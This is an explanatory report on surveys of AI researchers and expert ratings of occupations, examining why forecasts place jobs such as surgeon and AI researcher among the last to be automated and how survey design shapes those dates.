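# Which occupations experts expect AI to automate last, and why

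## What the surveys ask, and whom

Forecasts of which occupations artificial intelligence will automate last come largely from surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it with co-authors four times since 2016. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do a few specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. They also estimate, separately, when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every job.

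In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the forecasts for those two larger events were 69 years apart. The 50% year (the year by which the forecast gives an event an even chance of having become feasible) was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. This gap is odd because a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task a surgeon performs could presumably do the surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other job. On that reasoning, the date for all occupations should be close to the date for all tasks, or even before it. The years by which the forecasts give a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

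Either AI researchers believe that some occupations will remain unautomated for generations after machines can do everything else, or something in the survey produced the late date. To tell which, readers need to know exactly what AI Impacts asked, in what order, and who answered.

### The two definitions

The first event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people.

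Both definitions are strict. A surgical robot that a surgeon steers does not count, however good it is, because the machine must work unaided. A machine that operates as well as the best surgeon but costs ten times as much does not count either, because it must be both better and cheaper.

The bar is low in another respect, because respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". If someone could build a machine that did every part of a surgeon's work better and for less money, surgery would be fully automatable by the survey's definition, even if hospitals refused to buy the machine, regulators banned it and patients refused to be treated by it.

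AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore aspects of work for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gave the example of acceptance as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not qualify, because a jury is supposed to consist of people. The instruction excludes only aspects of occupations, not whole occupations. For a priest or a nanny, the respondent has to set aside whatever value comes from the worker being human, then estimate when the rest could be automated. It is not obvious how to do this, and two people could do it very differently.

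These instructions rule out two of the most common reasons for expecting a job to last: that law or custom will protect it, and that customers will want a person to do it. Respondents who follow the instructions can predict that a job will be automated late only because the work itself is hard for machines to do well and cheaply, but some respondents may not have followed them.

Second-hand accounts sometimes lose the definitions that make the gap puzzling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, cites the gap of more than 69 years but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", whereas the ESPAI wording is "every task". The gap would be much less puzzling if AI Impacts had used the review's wording, because machines that match a typical person in most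 professions fall well short of machines that beat human workers in all of them.

### The order of the questions

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. The HLMI question drew 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. Because AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, and a difference of 69 years is far too large to come from chance differences between them. But since no respondent gave both dates, nobody had to reconcile them.

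The two groups also came to their questions by different routes. Those who dated HLMI read the definition, together with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then answered. Those who dated FAOL did not get that instruction, and they had more to do first:

1. They read what it means for an occupation to be fully automatable.
2. They dated four named occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
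3. They answered what one may call the last-occupation question, in which they thought of an existing job likely to be among the final ones to become fully automatable, and dated that job.
4. They dated FAOL.

Before these respondents were asked about the automation of all occupations, they had already estimated when five jobs would be automated, the fifth of which they had picked for its resistance to automation. To be consistent, they could hardly give FAOL an earlier date than that fifth job. The HLMI group had not made these estimates first. Grace and colleagues mention both the preceding questions and the missing instruction as possible contributors to the gap, but say they do not know what accounts for it.

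A separate block of the 2023 survey covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. Each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, which gave around 250 estimates per task. In this block, a task counted as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab would need under a year to get AI to do it, whether or not any lab wanted to. That definition leaves out cost and whether AI beats human workers in general, so a date for laundry should be compared cautiously with a date for surgeons.

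### Two ways of giving a date

AI Impacts collected every date in one of two forms, and each respondent kept the same form throughout the survey.

In the fixed-probabilities form, the question gives three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the respondent fills in the number of years until each. For HLMI, a respondent might write 5, 20 and 60 years. In the fixed-years form, the question gives the years and the respondent fills in the probabilities. For HLMI in 2023, the years were 10, 20 and 40, and the same respondent might write 25%, 50% and 75%.

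These made-up answers express roughly the same belief, but real respondents' answers implied systematically later dates in the fixed-years form. This matters a good deal for the very late forecasts, because a person who thinks an event is far off never names a date in that form and only gives small probabilities for the horizons offered.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability to get a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ for the chance that the event has become feasible by time $t$. They then average these curves to get the aggregate forecast, $F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$. The 50% year is when $F(t)$ reaches one half.

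The years 2047 and 2116 are therefore points on an averaged curve, and a typical respondent may not have had either date in mind.

### Who answered

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The second round ran from June to August 2022, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which made the sample nearly four times as large. The expansion does not seem to have changed the mix of opinion much, since Grace and colleagues found similar views among respondents from the old and new venues.

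| Survey | Venues | Respondents | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts has documented the 2023 round in the most detail. The organisers found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at the six venues in 2022, or 92% of the authors. They offered money to one random group of 1,003 and nothing to another group of the same size, compared the response rates, and then offered $50 to everyone. Of the addresses, 1,607 did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those reached the end.

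The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people with strong opinions from selecting themselves in or out, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The organisers also had test respondents explain aloud how they understood the questions as they took the survey. To fit in more questions without making the survey longer, they put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the 2,778 participants gave only 774 answers on full automation of labour (FAOL).

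The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, has the fullest account of its design. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. All the 2024 dates in the table come from Portfolio. For HLMI in the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the project's own short notice, confirms the number of respondents. It also describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right if the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

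The fourth ESPAI is easy to confuse with another survey reported in the same autumn. On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That survey was very probably a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from the first days of October 2026, in which nearly 40% favoured slowing down and 15.7% a temporary halt, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The reported majority does not match the fourth ESPAI, in which, by Portfolio's account, 34% preferred slower progress and another 34% preferred faster. The Cybernews poll's reported results concern risk and the arrival of human-level AI, and have no bearing on which jobs will be automated last.

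### What the respondents know

A response rate of 10% or 15% is close to what would be expected for a very large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. It matters more whether those who answered differ from those who did not. In 2023 invitees with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, women about 66% as likely, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia 84% as likely. Because this last group tends to expect HLMI sooner, a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably scarce in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. None of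 these differences looks large enough to move a forecast by decades, although nobody has measured the effect of the missing company researchers.

The bigger limitation is the respondents' expertise. Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape progress. Predicting when a job will be automated also requires knowledge of the job. An AI researcher who says that surgery will take a long time to automate understands machine learning but has only a layman's view of what surgeons do. Surgery and truck driving are also physical work, and none of the six venues specialises in robotics.

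AI researcher is the only one of the four named occupations that the respondents know firsthand. Somewhat surprisingly, the question they skipped most often in 2023 was how many years it would take to automate AI researchers, though 90% of those who saw it answered. Those who skipped it may have found it awkward, or known enough about the work to see how hard the question was to answer.

AI Impacts sees little reason to treat the forecasts as highly reliable, but defends them as rough estimates from relatively well-informed people. Some have long suspected that people who predict human-level AI tend to place it about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* traces this pattern to work by Armstrong and Sotala and warns that it rests on a limited dataset. The last two HLMI forecasts, at 24 and 18 years, fall in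 that range, but the 2016 forecast, at 45 years, does not. The 2023 forecast for all occupations was 93 years, so a habit of saying "about twenty years" cannot explain it.

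## Dates for named occupations, and the jobs respondents name as last

AI Impacts asked about the same four occupations in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines to be able to do the work of a truck driver or a retail salesperson by about 2035, that of a surgeon after 2050, and that of an AI researcher even later.

### The four dates

Grace and colleagues plot these dates on a chart but do not give them as numbers. Readers can still estimate them, because the chart appears to list its milestones in order of date, and the paper's preprint gives the number of years for several neighbouring tasks. Truck driver is between two tasks that respondents expected in 12 years, so its 50% year is about 2035. Retail salesperson comes before both of those tasks but after all 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years.

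Surgeon comes much further down the list, after the solution of a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which respondents expected in 27 years, or 2050. AI researcher comes after surgeon and before full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Occupation | 50% year, 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023, in years | Confidence interval | Change from 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
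| Retail salesperson | By about 2035 | 3.5 earlier | 1.0 to 5.9 earlier | Later |
| Truck driver | About 2035 | 0.1 later | 2.7 later to 2.4 earlier | Later |
| Surgeon | After 2050 | 5.9 earlier | 0.3 to 11.6 earlier | Later |
| AI researcher | After surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 earlier | 8.6 to 35.1 earlier | Earlier |
| Job the respondent named as last | Not given | 31.7 earlier | 4.5 to 59.0 earlier | Not given |

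AI researcher had the latest date of the four jobs in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2016 and 2023 its date moved earlier while the other three moved later, so it must have been last by a wider margin in 2016. Grace and colleagues also chart how far each forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher moved earlier by more than 13 years and surgeon by less, so the two jobs were further apart in 2022 than in 2023. Portfolio's 2024 dates are for all tasks and all occupations, so they can't be used to compare the four jobs.

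The dates for surgeon and AI researcher, both after 2050, are hard to reconcile with the same survey's 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was 2047. HLMI covers every task that a surgeon or an AI researcher performs. The puzzle about FAOL therefore appears, on a smaller scale, even when respondents date a single familiar job, so it does not depend on their having to imagine all occupations at once.

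By contrast, respondents expected the jobs of truck driver and retail salesperson to be fully automatable more than a decade before HLMI, as they should if some jobs are easier to automate than others. All four jobs came from the same block of questions, with the same definition of a fully automatable occupation, so an explanation of the late dates for the other two has to fit these earlier dates as well.

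### How the dates moved

The changes from 2022 to 2023 in the table come from respondents who answered the fixed-probabilities form, which asks each person directly for a 50% year. Grace and colleagues compare trimmed means, which are averages that leave out a share of the highest and lowest answers. An ordinary average would be useless because a few people answer "never", which the analysts coded in 2023 as 100,000,000 years.

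The date for AI researcher moved by far the most of the four. The interval for that change is wide, from 8.6 to 35.1 years, but even its lower end is larger than the central estimate for any of the other three. The change for surgeon is much less certain, since its interval only just excludes zero. The intervals are wide partly because the 2022 sample was small. Only 202 people dated FAOL that year, and if they split evenly between the two forms, about 100 used this one.

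Grace and colleagues write that all four occupations moved earlier, but in their table the average answer for truck driver moved slightly later. The statement could still be true of the aggregate forecasts, which also include the fixed-years form. The calendar date may even have moved later, because the test seems to compare the number of years remaining, and the surveys were 14 months apart. Someone who gives the same number of years both times has moved the date about a year later.

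Two changes to the survey could have caused some of this movement. AI Impacts added four venues, but for each of the four jobs, the dates from researchers at the old and new venues differed by less than half a year. It also changed the order and flow of some questions between the two rounds, and it is harder to tell what effect that had. Still, reordering questions seems unlikely to have brought the date for AI researcher forward by two decades while leaving the date for truck driver unchanged, so it is more likely that researchers changed their minds.

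OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which may explain the pattern, since selling and research consist largely of working with language and driving does not. The dates for some of the narrower tasks fit this explanation. The date for writing a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list moved about 6 years earlier, whereas the dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO barely moved.

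Other tasks fit the ChatGPT explanation badly. Respondents moved up the date at which a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres by 3.5 years, although language models had little to do with running. The date for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, the closest to research of the tasks in both surveys, did not move, though with an interval of about seven years either way. It would probably have moved if better language models had convinced people that machines would soon do research. Respondents were asked for numbers for each job, not reasons, so the ChatGPT explanation remains a guess.

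The estimate for AI researcher may have fallen by so many years partly because it was the longest of the four job estimates. When respondents shorten every estimate by the same proportion, the longest ones fall by the most years. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93. Both shrank by about a third, but that took 13 years off the first and 49 off the second.

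This cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents expected surgeons to be automated later than HLMI would arrive, yet brought the surgeon date forward by fewer years than the HLMI date. They seem to have become more optimistic about automating their own work than about automating surgery.

AI researcher stands out even more over the longer period since 2016. Grace and colleagues compare dates for 18 tasks, 15 of which had later dates in the recent surveys than in 2016. The dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon also became later, but the date for AI researcher became earlier. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected a smaller gap between their own job and the other three than respondents did in 2016.

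### The job of AI researcher and the tasks inside it

Seven of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey were new, and three of those are things AI researchers do at work. Readers can therefore compare the dates given for the job with the dates given for some of its tasks.

| What the machine has to do | 50% year, 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it so that it does better on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 |
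| Replicate a study published at a leading machine learning conference | About 2035 |
| Take a research question in one sentence, carry out a study and write a paper that such a conference could accept | About 2042 |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | After 2050 |

In each of the three tasks, the machine gets no human input after the initial description. Writing the paper is especially demanding, and a machine that could do it could produce the kind of work that got the respondents into the survey. Even so, they expect their job to be automated at least eight years after the paper-writing task is.

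Some of the difference comes from the definitions. A job counts as automated only if machines beat human workers on both quality and cost, but a task can count as feasible without this. A system that wrote one acceptable paper for a million dollars would meet the definition for the task but not the one for the job. A system whose papers were only as good as the average conference paper might also fall short of the job definition, whatever its price, because it has to do better than human workers. But the same definitions apply to the other occupations, and for at least one of them they do not seem to have added much to the difference.

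Two of the 39 tasks overlap with the work of a retail salesperson. Folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee covers some of the handling of goods, and handling telephone banking as well as a human operator, including one-off requests, covers some of the dealing with customers. Respondents expected AI to be able to do both tasks within ten years and the full job within about 12. So asking about a whole job instead of a task does not always add decades to the forecast.

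Respondents must therefore have thought that an AI researcher's job involves something difficult beyond the three tasks, or have approached the question about their own job differently, but the survey data don't show which.

The most obvious omission from the paper-writing task is choosing the question, because the machine is given one. Many researchers would call this choice the hardest part of their work, but the mathematics tasks give some reason to doubt that it accounts for the whole difference. In the theorem task, the machine has to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, routinely and on its own. Respondents expected this in 22 years, only three years later than the machine learning paper. If finding a good problem were the reason they expected research to be automated only well after 2050, they should have given the theorem task a much later date.

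An AI researcher may also supervise students, decide which projects get limited computing time, persuade colleagues to pursue an idea, or stay with a line of work for years before it produces anything. A conference paper is a fairly short project with a clear standard of success. It would be reasonable to expect machines to manage such projects long before they can run a research programme, but again nobody asked the respondents whether they think so.

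A job can also come later than its parts without containing any unusually hard part. Let $T_1, \dots, T_k$ be the times at which machines master each of the $k$ tasks in a job. Setting aside the question of cost, the job becomes automatable only at the latest of these times, so

$$P(\text{job by } t) = P(T_1 \le t, \dots, T_k \le t) \le \min_j P(T_j \le t).$$

If a job has ten tasks, and each independently has a 93% chance of being feasible by some year, the probability that all ten are feasible by then is $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. Someone could therefore be fairly confident about every task and still give the whole job no better than even odds, without contradicting themselves. In practice the tasks are not independent, because a system that can design a good experiment is also likely to be good at interpreting one, so the gap between the odds for each task and for the whole job is smaller.

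This arithmetic might explain why the job of AI researcher comes after the paper-writing task, but it doesn't explain why the job comes after HLMI. HLMI covers far more tasks than any single job, so by the same reasoning its probability by a given year should be lower than the probability for AI researcher.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may think of physical work when they read about automating an occupation, but not when they read about automating a task. That could help explain the date for surgeons. It hardly applies to AI research, which is mostly done on a computer.

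### The jobs respondents name as last

The four dates don't establish which job respondents expect to be automated last, because the survey's designers chose the four jobs. AI researcher has the latest date of the four, but respondents might have given a later one for judges, nurses or plumbers if asked. The last-occupation question avoids this problem because respondents choose the job themselves.

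For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the job families of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They report the five most common:

| O*NET job family | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

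These job families are broad. "Computer and mathematical" includes software developers, statisticians and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. "Management" includes chief executives and legislators, and the arts family includes athletes as well as novelists and musicians. A count of 91 for computer and mathematical jobs therefore does not mean that 91 people wrote "AI researcher".

Respondents did not agree on which occupation would be automated last. Computing and mathematics, the most popular of the five families, received only 14 more answers than the natural and social sciences. The five families add up to 312 answers, but Grace and colleagues do not give the total across all occupations. The 774 people who dated FAOL had all reached the last-occupation question just before. If every one of them named a job, the five families account for about 40% of the answers, and computing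 and mathematics for about 12%. If hardly anyone named a job outside the five families, the share for computing and mathematics rises to about 29%.

The top five families do not include teachers, social workers, clergy, lawyers, judges, electricians or plumbers, although people often name jobs like these when they discuss what machines will never do. Respondents may have left them out because the survey told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, and a priest or a judge has more of that advantage than a physicist. But each missing family could have received up to 39 answers, and if the total was close to 774, the missing families together received more than the top five. So the counts are better evidence that many respondents think scientific and technical work is hard to automate than that few think the same of care, teaching or skilled trades.

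The answers also fit the dates for the named jobs reasonably well. Surgeons belong to the healthcare family, which came third, while truck drivers and retail salespeople belong to families outside the top five.

After naming a job, respondents estimated when it would be automated. Grace and colleagues report that this date moved 31.7 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but they do not report the date itself. To be consistent, a respondent who names a job as one of the last should not expect it to be automated before AI researcher, or expect FAOL to arrive before it is automated. If every respondent were consistent, the averaged curve for the last job would lie between the curves for AI researcher and FAOL, which would put its 50% year in the 2023 survey after 2050 and no later than 2116. The size of the shift suggests that the date is closely tied to FAOL, whose date moved by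 37.5 years in the same comparison, but the intervals are so wide that the two shifts could be quite different.

Respondents named different jobs as the last to be automated, so the average of their dates is later than the average they would give for any one of those jobs. Suppose one respondent expects machines to be able to do surgery in 2100 and mathematics in 2040, while another expects the reverse. Both give 2100 for the last job, so the average is 2100. But if both had dated surgery, the average would have been 2070, and the same goes for mathematics. The date for "the last job" can therefore be very late even if respondents, as a group, do not expect any particular job to last that long.

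Respondents' answers are spread across the job families, which suggests that they disagree a great deal about which job will be automated last. The last-occupation date should therefore be read as a forecast for whichever job each person finds hardest to imagine automating, not as a forecast for computer scientists, even though theirs is the family named most often.

### Whether AI researchers favour their own trade

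AI researchers gave their own job the latest date of the four named occupations, and the job family they most often named as last also includes their own job. An obvious explanation is that they overrate how hard their work is, as people in many professions probably would.

The order of the questions could have made this worse, because respondents were asked about AI researchers immediately before the last-occupation question. They also answered quickly, with Grace and colleagues estimating a median of 16 minutes for the whole survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. People who answer quickly about a subject they have not considered much are likely to name whatever comes to mind.

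The effect cannot have been overwhelming, because at least seven in ten of those who named a job chose one outside computing and mathematics. Mentioning a job does not seem to be enough to make people name it, since few people named jobs in sales or transport, but it may be enough when the job is already a plausible answer.

It is harder to interpret why respondents skipped the AI researcher item. It was the most skipped question only in the fixed-probabilities form, where 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across questions. This comparison excludes free-response questions, so it does not show how many people declined to name a last job.

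The missing answers can have had only a limited effect on the forecast. If everyone who skipped the item expected the job to last practically forever, the overall forecast in that form would reach 50% when the curve for those who answered reaches about 55%. If they all expected automation almost immediately, it would reach 50% when that curve reaches about 45%. The curve rises slowly for a late and uncertain event, so those two points could be many years apart, but including the missing answers could not move AI researcher into the group of jobs expected to be automated early.

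Several facts suggest that respondents did not give their own job a late date simply out of professional pride. They expected machines to fine-tune models within five years and to replicate published studies within 12, which people trying to make their work sound irreplaceable would not say. Between 2022 and 2023, the date they gave for their own job also moved earlier by more than the dates for the other three. It should have changed more slowly if they had a fixed belief that their own work was especially difficult.

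AI researchers may give their own job a late date because they know it well, rather than out of vanity. They know the parts of their work that never appear in a paper, whereas truck driving looks like a single task from the outside. A job seems easier to automate to people who cannot see most of what it involves, so respondents may be roughly right about AI research but give dates that are too early for the other occupations.

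Respondents may also have put AI research near the end because they think that machines able to do it better and more cheaply than people might quickly work out how to do everything else. Someone who believes this should expect few jobs to outlast AI researcher for long, however difficult AI research itself is. AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about a related argument, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% considered the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. So this reasoning could explain some of the late dates, but probably not most of them.

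Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking surgeons, truck drivers and salespeople to estimate when all four jobs will be automated. If each group put its own job later than outsiders did, that would suggest that people judge their own work differently, whether out of pride or knowledge. If surgeons and drivers agreed with AI researchers that AI research comes last, favouritism would be a much less likely explanation. A cheaper experiment would be to show only half of the respondents the AI researcher item before the last-occupation question, and see whether the other half named computing jobs less often.

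Even a strong bias of this kind would not explain the date for surgeon. Respondents have no professional stake in surgery, yet they put it after both HLMI and the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics.

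## Expert ratings of many occupations, and the reasons behind them

The ESPAI gives dates but no reasons, so the reasons have to come from studies in which experts rated dozens of occupations, or hundreds of the tasks within them. Few of these ratings include a date, but they cover enough kinds of work for readers to see what the supposedly safe jobs have in common.

### Three obstacles to automation

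The best-known ratings come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They read the O*NET description of each job and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do its tasks, given enough data. They gave a job a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

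Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, counts 37 jobs labelled 1 and describes the labellers as a small group of economists and machine learning researchers. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) instead gives the number of experts at the workshop as 70, perhaps confusing it with the number of occupations, which was also 70.

Frey and Osborne argued that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, unless it ran into one of three obstacles.

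One obstacle to automation is perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble recognising objects in a cluttered space, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping something. A private home was therefore harder for them than a warehouse. Engineers can sometimes get around the problem by changing the surroundings, as Kiva Systems did when it put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could work out their location.

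Creative intelligence is another barrier to automation. Frey and Osborne thought the difficulty was in stating what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to program it, especially since people disagree about this and change their minds. They did not think it was hard to make a computer produce something new.

The last is social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care. A machine would have to recognise emotions as they arise and respond sensibly. Frey and Osborne cited the Loebner Prize as evidence that machines were far from this. In that yearly contest, chat programs had so far failed to convince judges that they were human. This evidence is almost a decade older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what machines can now do in a written conversation.

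### How the model rates a surgeon

Frey and Osborne extended their 70 labels to 702 occupations using nine O*NET variables they chose to represent the three obstacles. One is manual dexterity, whose scale runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to performing open-heart surgery. In a sketch of how the obstacles might work, they used the surgeon as their example of a job that is safe because it requires perception and manipulation.

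The classification they used treats physicians and surgeons as one occupation, and the researchers gave it a 0. A statistical model then learned how the labels depend on the nine variables. If $x$ stands for a job's nine scores and $f(x)$ for how automatable the model takes such a job to be, the probability of a 1 is

$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}.$$

The model treats jobs with similar scores as about equally automatable. For a job unlike any of the 70, its estimate moves towards a probability of one half, so a middling figure can just mean that the model had too few similar jobs to compare.

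Physicians and surgeons scored 0.0042, the 15th lowest of the 702 occupations. Computer and information research scientists, the closest category to AI researchers, scored 0.015, the 69th lowest. Both jobs that ESPAI respondents expected to be automated late are therefore in the safest tenth of this ranking.

For surgeons, though, the result is hardly independent of the researchers' opinion, because the model was trained on the 0 the researchers gave them. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons had no label, and the model gave them 0.0036, but it was also trained on labels of 0 for physicians and dentists, whose work is similar.

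Nor does skill with the hands seem to be what makes a job safe in this model. Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into three groups by probability and averaged their O*NET scores:

| O*NET variable | Low probability of automation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
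| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

The safest jobs need the least manual dexterity on average, and the most originality and social skill. Dexterity may still matter for surgeons, because theirs is extreme and the model allows for unusual effects at the extremes. But their low figure is probably due at least as much to being grouped with physicians in one occupation, since physicians care for patients and don't need to be good with their hands. Frey and Osborne expected the problems of perception and manipulation to be solved gradually, and the creative and social obstacles to last longer.

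The five safest occupations in their ranking are recreational therapists, supervisors of mechanics and repairers, emergency management directors, social workers in mental health and substance abuse, and audiologists. The order within this group means little, since the probabilities of automation range only from 0.0028 to 0.0033. It is more informative that therapy, social work and supervision jobs are common near the top of the list.

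Even this result depends partly on the choice of variables. One of the nine variables measures assisting and caring for others, and the 70 labelled jobs include nurses, clergy, childcare workers and preschool teachers, all labelled 0. No variable measures how long a project lasts or how difficult the reasoning is. A model built on these variables can easily classify a therapist as safe, but it would leave out much of what might make research hard to automate.

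Frey and Osborne tested the model 100 times by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one job labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers applied their labels consistently, but it doesn't test whether the labels were right. Frey and Osborne also gave no date for their probabilities, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance.

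### Whole jobs or separate tasks

The main objection to this method is that the researchers labelled whole jobs, although an occupation contains many tasks and people with the same job title often do different ones. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk, but *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) cites an estimate based on a survey of adult skills that put 9% of US workers at high risk.

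The objection matters more for estimating how many jobs will be automated soon than for identifying which will be automated last. Frey and Osborne labelled a job 1 only if they believed machines could do every task in it, which is close to the ESPAI's standard for a fully automatable occupation. But a 0 doesn't show which tasks machines can't do. Surgeons would get a 0 whether machines could do none of their tasks or all of them except obtaining a patient's consent.

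A small group also chose all the labels, which might therefore reflect its members' views. Walsh checked this in early 2017 by giving the same 70 jobs to 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of The Conversation, a news site. They marked whether each job was at risk of automation within two decades.

| Group | Average number of jobs marked at risk, out of 70 | Median 50% year for human-level AI |
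|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 36.5 | 2039 |

The original researchers had classified 37 jobs as at risk, closer to the readers' average than to that of either expert group. Walsh also found that people who expected human-level AI later tended to classify fewer jobs as at risk, so a job's rating partly reflects how fast the rater expects AI to progress.

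The difference between the AI and robotics experts is small enough to be due to chance. The ESPAI doesn't recruit from any robotics venue, so it is somewhat reassuring that people who build robots don't seem much more pessimistic about automation overall. But Walsh's 2017 paper reports only how many jobs each group marked, not which ones, so the groups could still disagree about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

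Walsh's AI experts gave the same year, 2061, as the 2016 ESPAI, even though he asked about machines that match a typical person in most professions, a much lower bar than HLMI. The match may be a coincidence, since the surveys drew on different conferences and combined the answers differently, or respondents may pay limited attention to exact definitions.

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts in AI, robotics and related fields about tasks rather than whole jobs. Each expert saw the five most important tasks of each of five occupations and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). The experts gave about 4,600 ratings, and the researchers used a statistical model to extend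 these to 2,067 work activities across the economy.

Teaching was rated the hardest work to automate. College teaching in the humanities scored 1.06, choreographing dances 1.19 and counselling people on mental health or personal achievement 1.38. Of the 22 major groups of occupations, education and libraries had the lowest score, at 1.72, followed by community and social service at 1.83, law at 1.98 and management at 2.17. Production had the highest, at 3.40.

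Duckworth and colleagues found that installation, programming and technology design were the skills most strongly associated with a low score. They remark that the experts who took part are either fairly safe from automation or wrong about their own work. The same doubt applies to the ESPAI, whose respondents also expected their own line of work to be among the last to be automated.

Again, the experts did not rate jobs that need dexterity as harder to automate. They rated jobs that need finger dexterity and a steady hand as slightly more automatable, and several kinds of sewing scored 4.00. Yet many people still sew clothes for a living. Low wages might explain some of that, because the experts rated whether automation was possible, not whether it was worth buying. They might also have underestimated how hard it is to handle soft cloth. If AI experts tend to underestimate how hard manual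 work is to automate, their dates for truck drivers may be too early, and perhaps those for surgeons as well.

The scores for whole occupations are a poor guide to what will be automated last because they are averages. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, and nine score 4 and one scores 1. No machine can take over the job until someone solves the tenth task, even though the average of 3.7 makes the job look almost fully automatable. Another job whose tasks all score 2 looks much safer, but a single advance might automate all of them.

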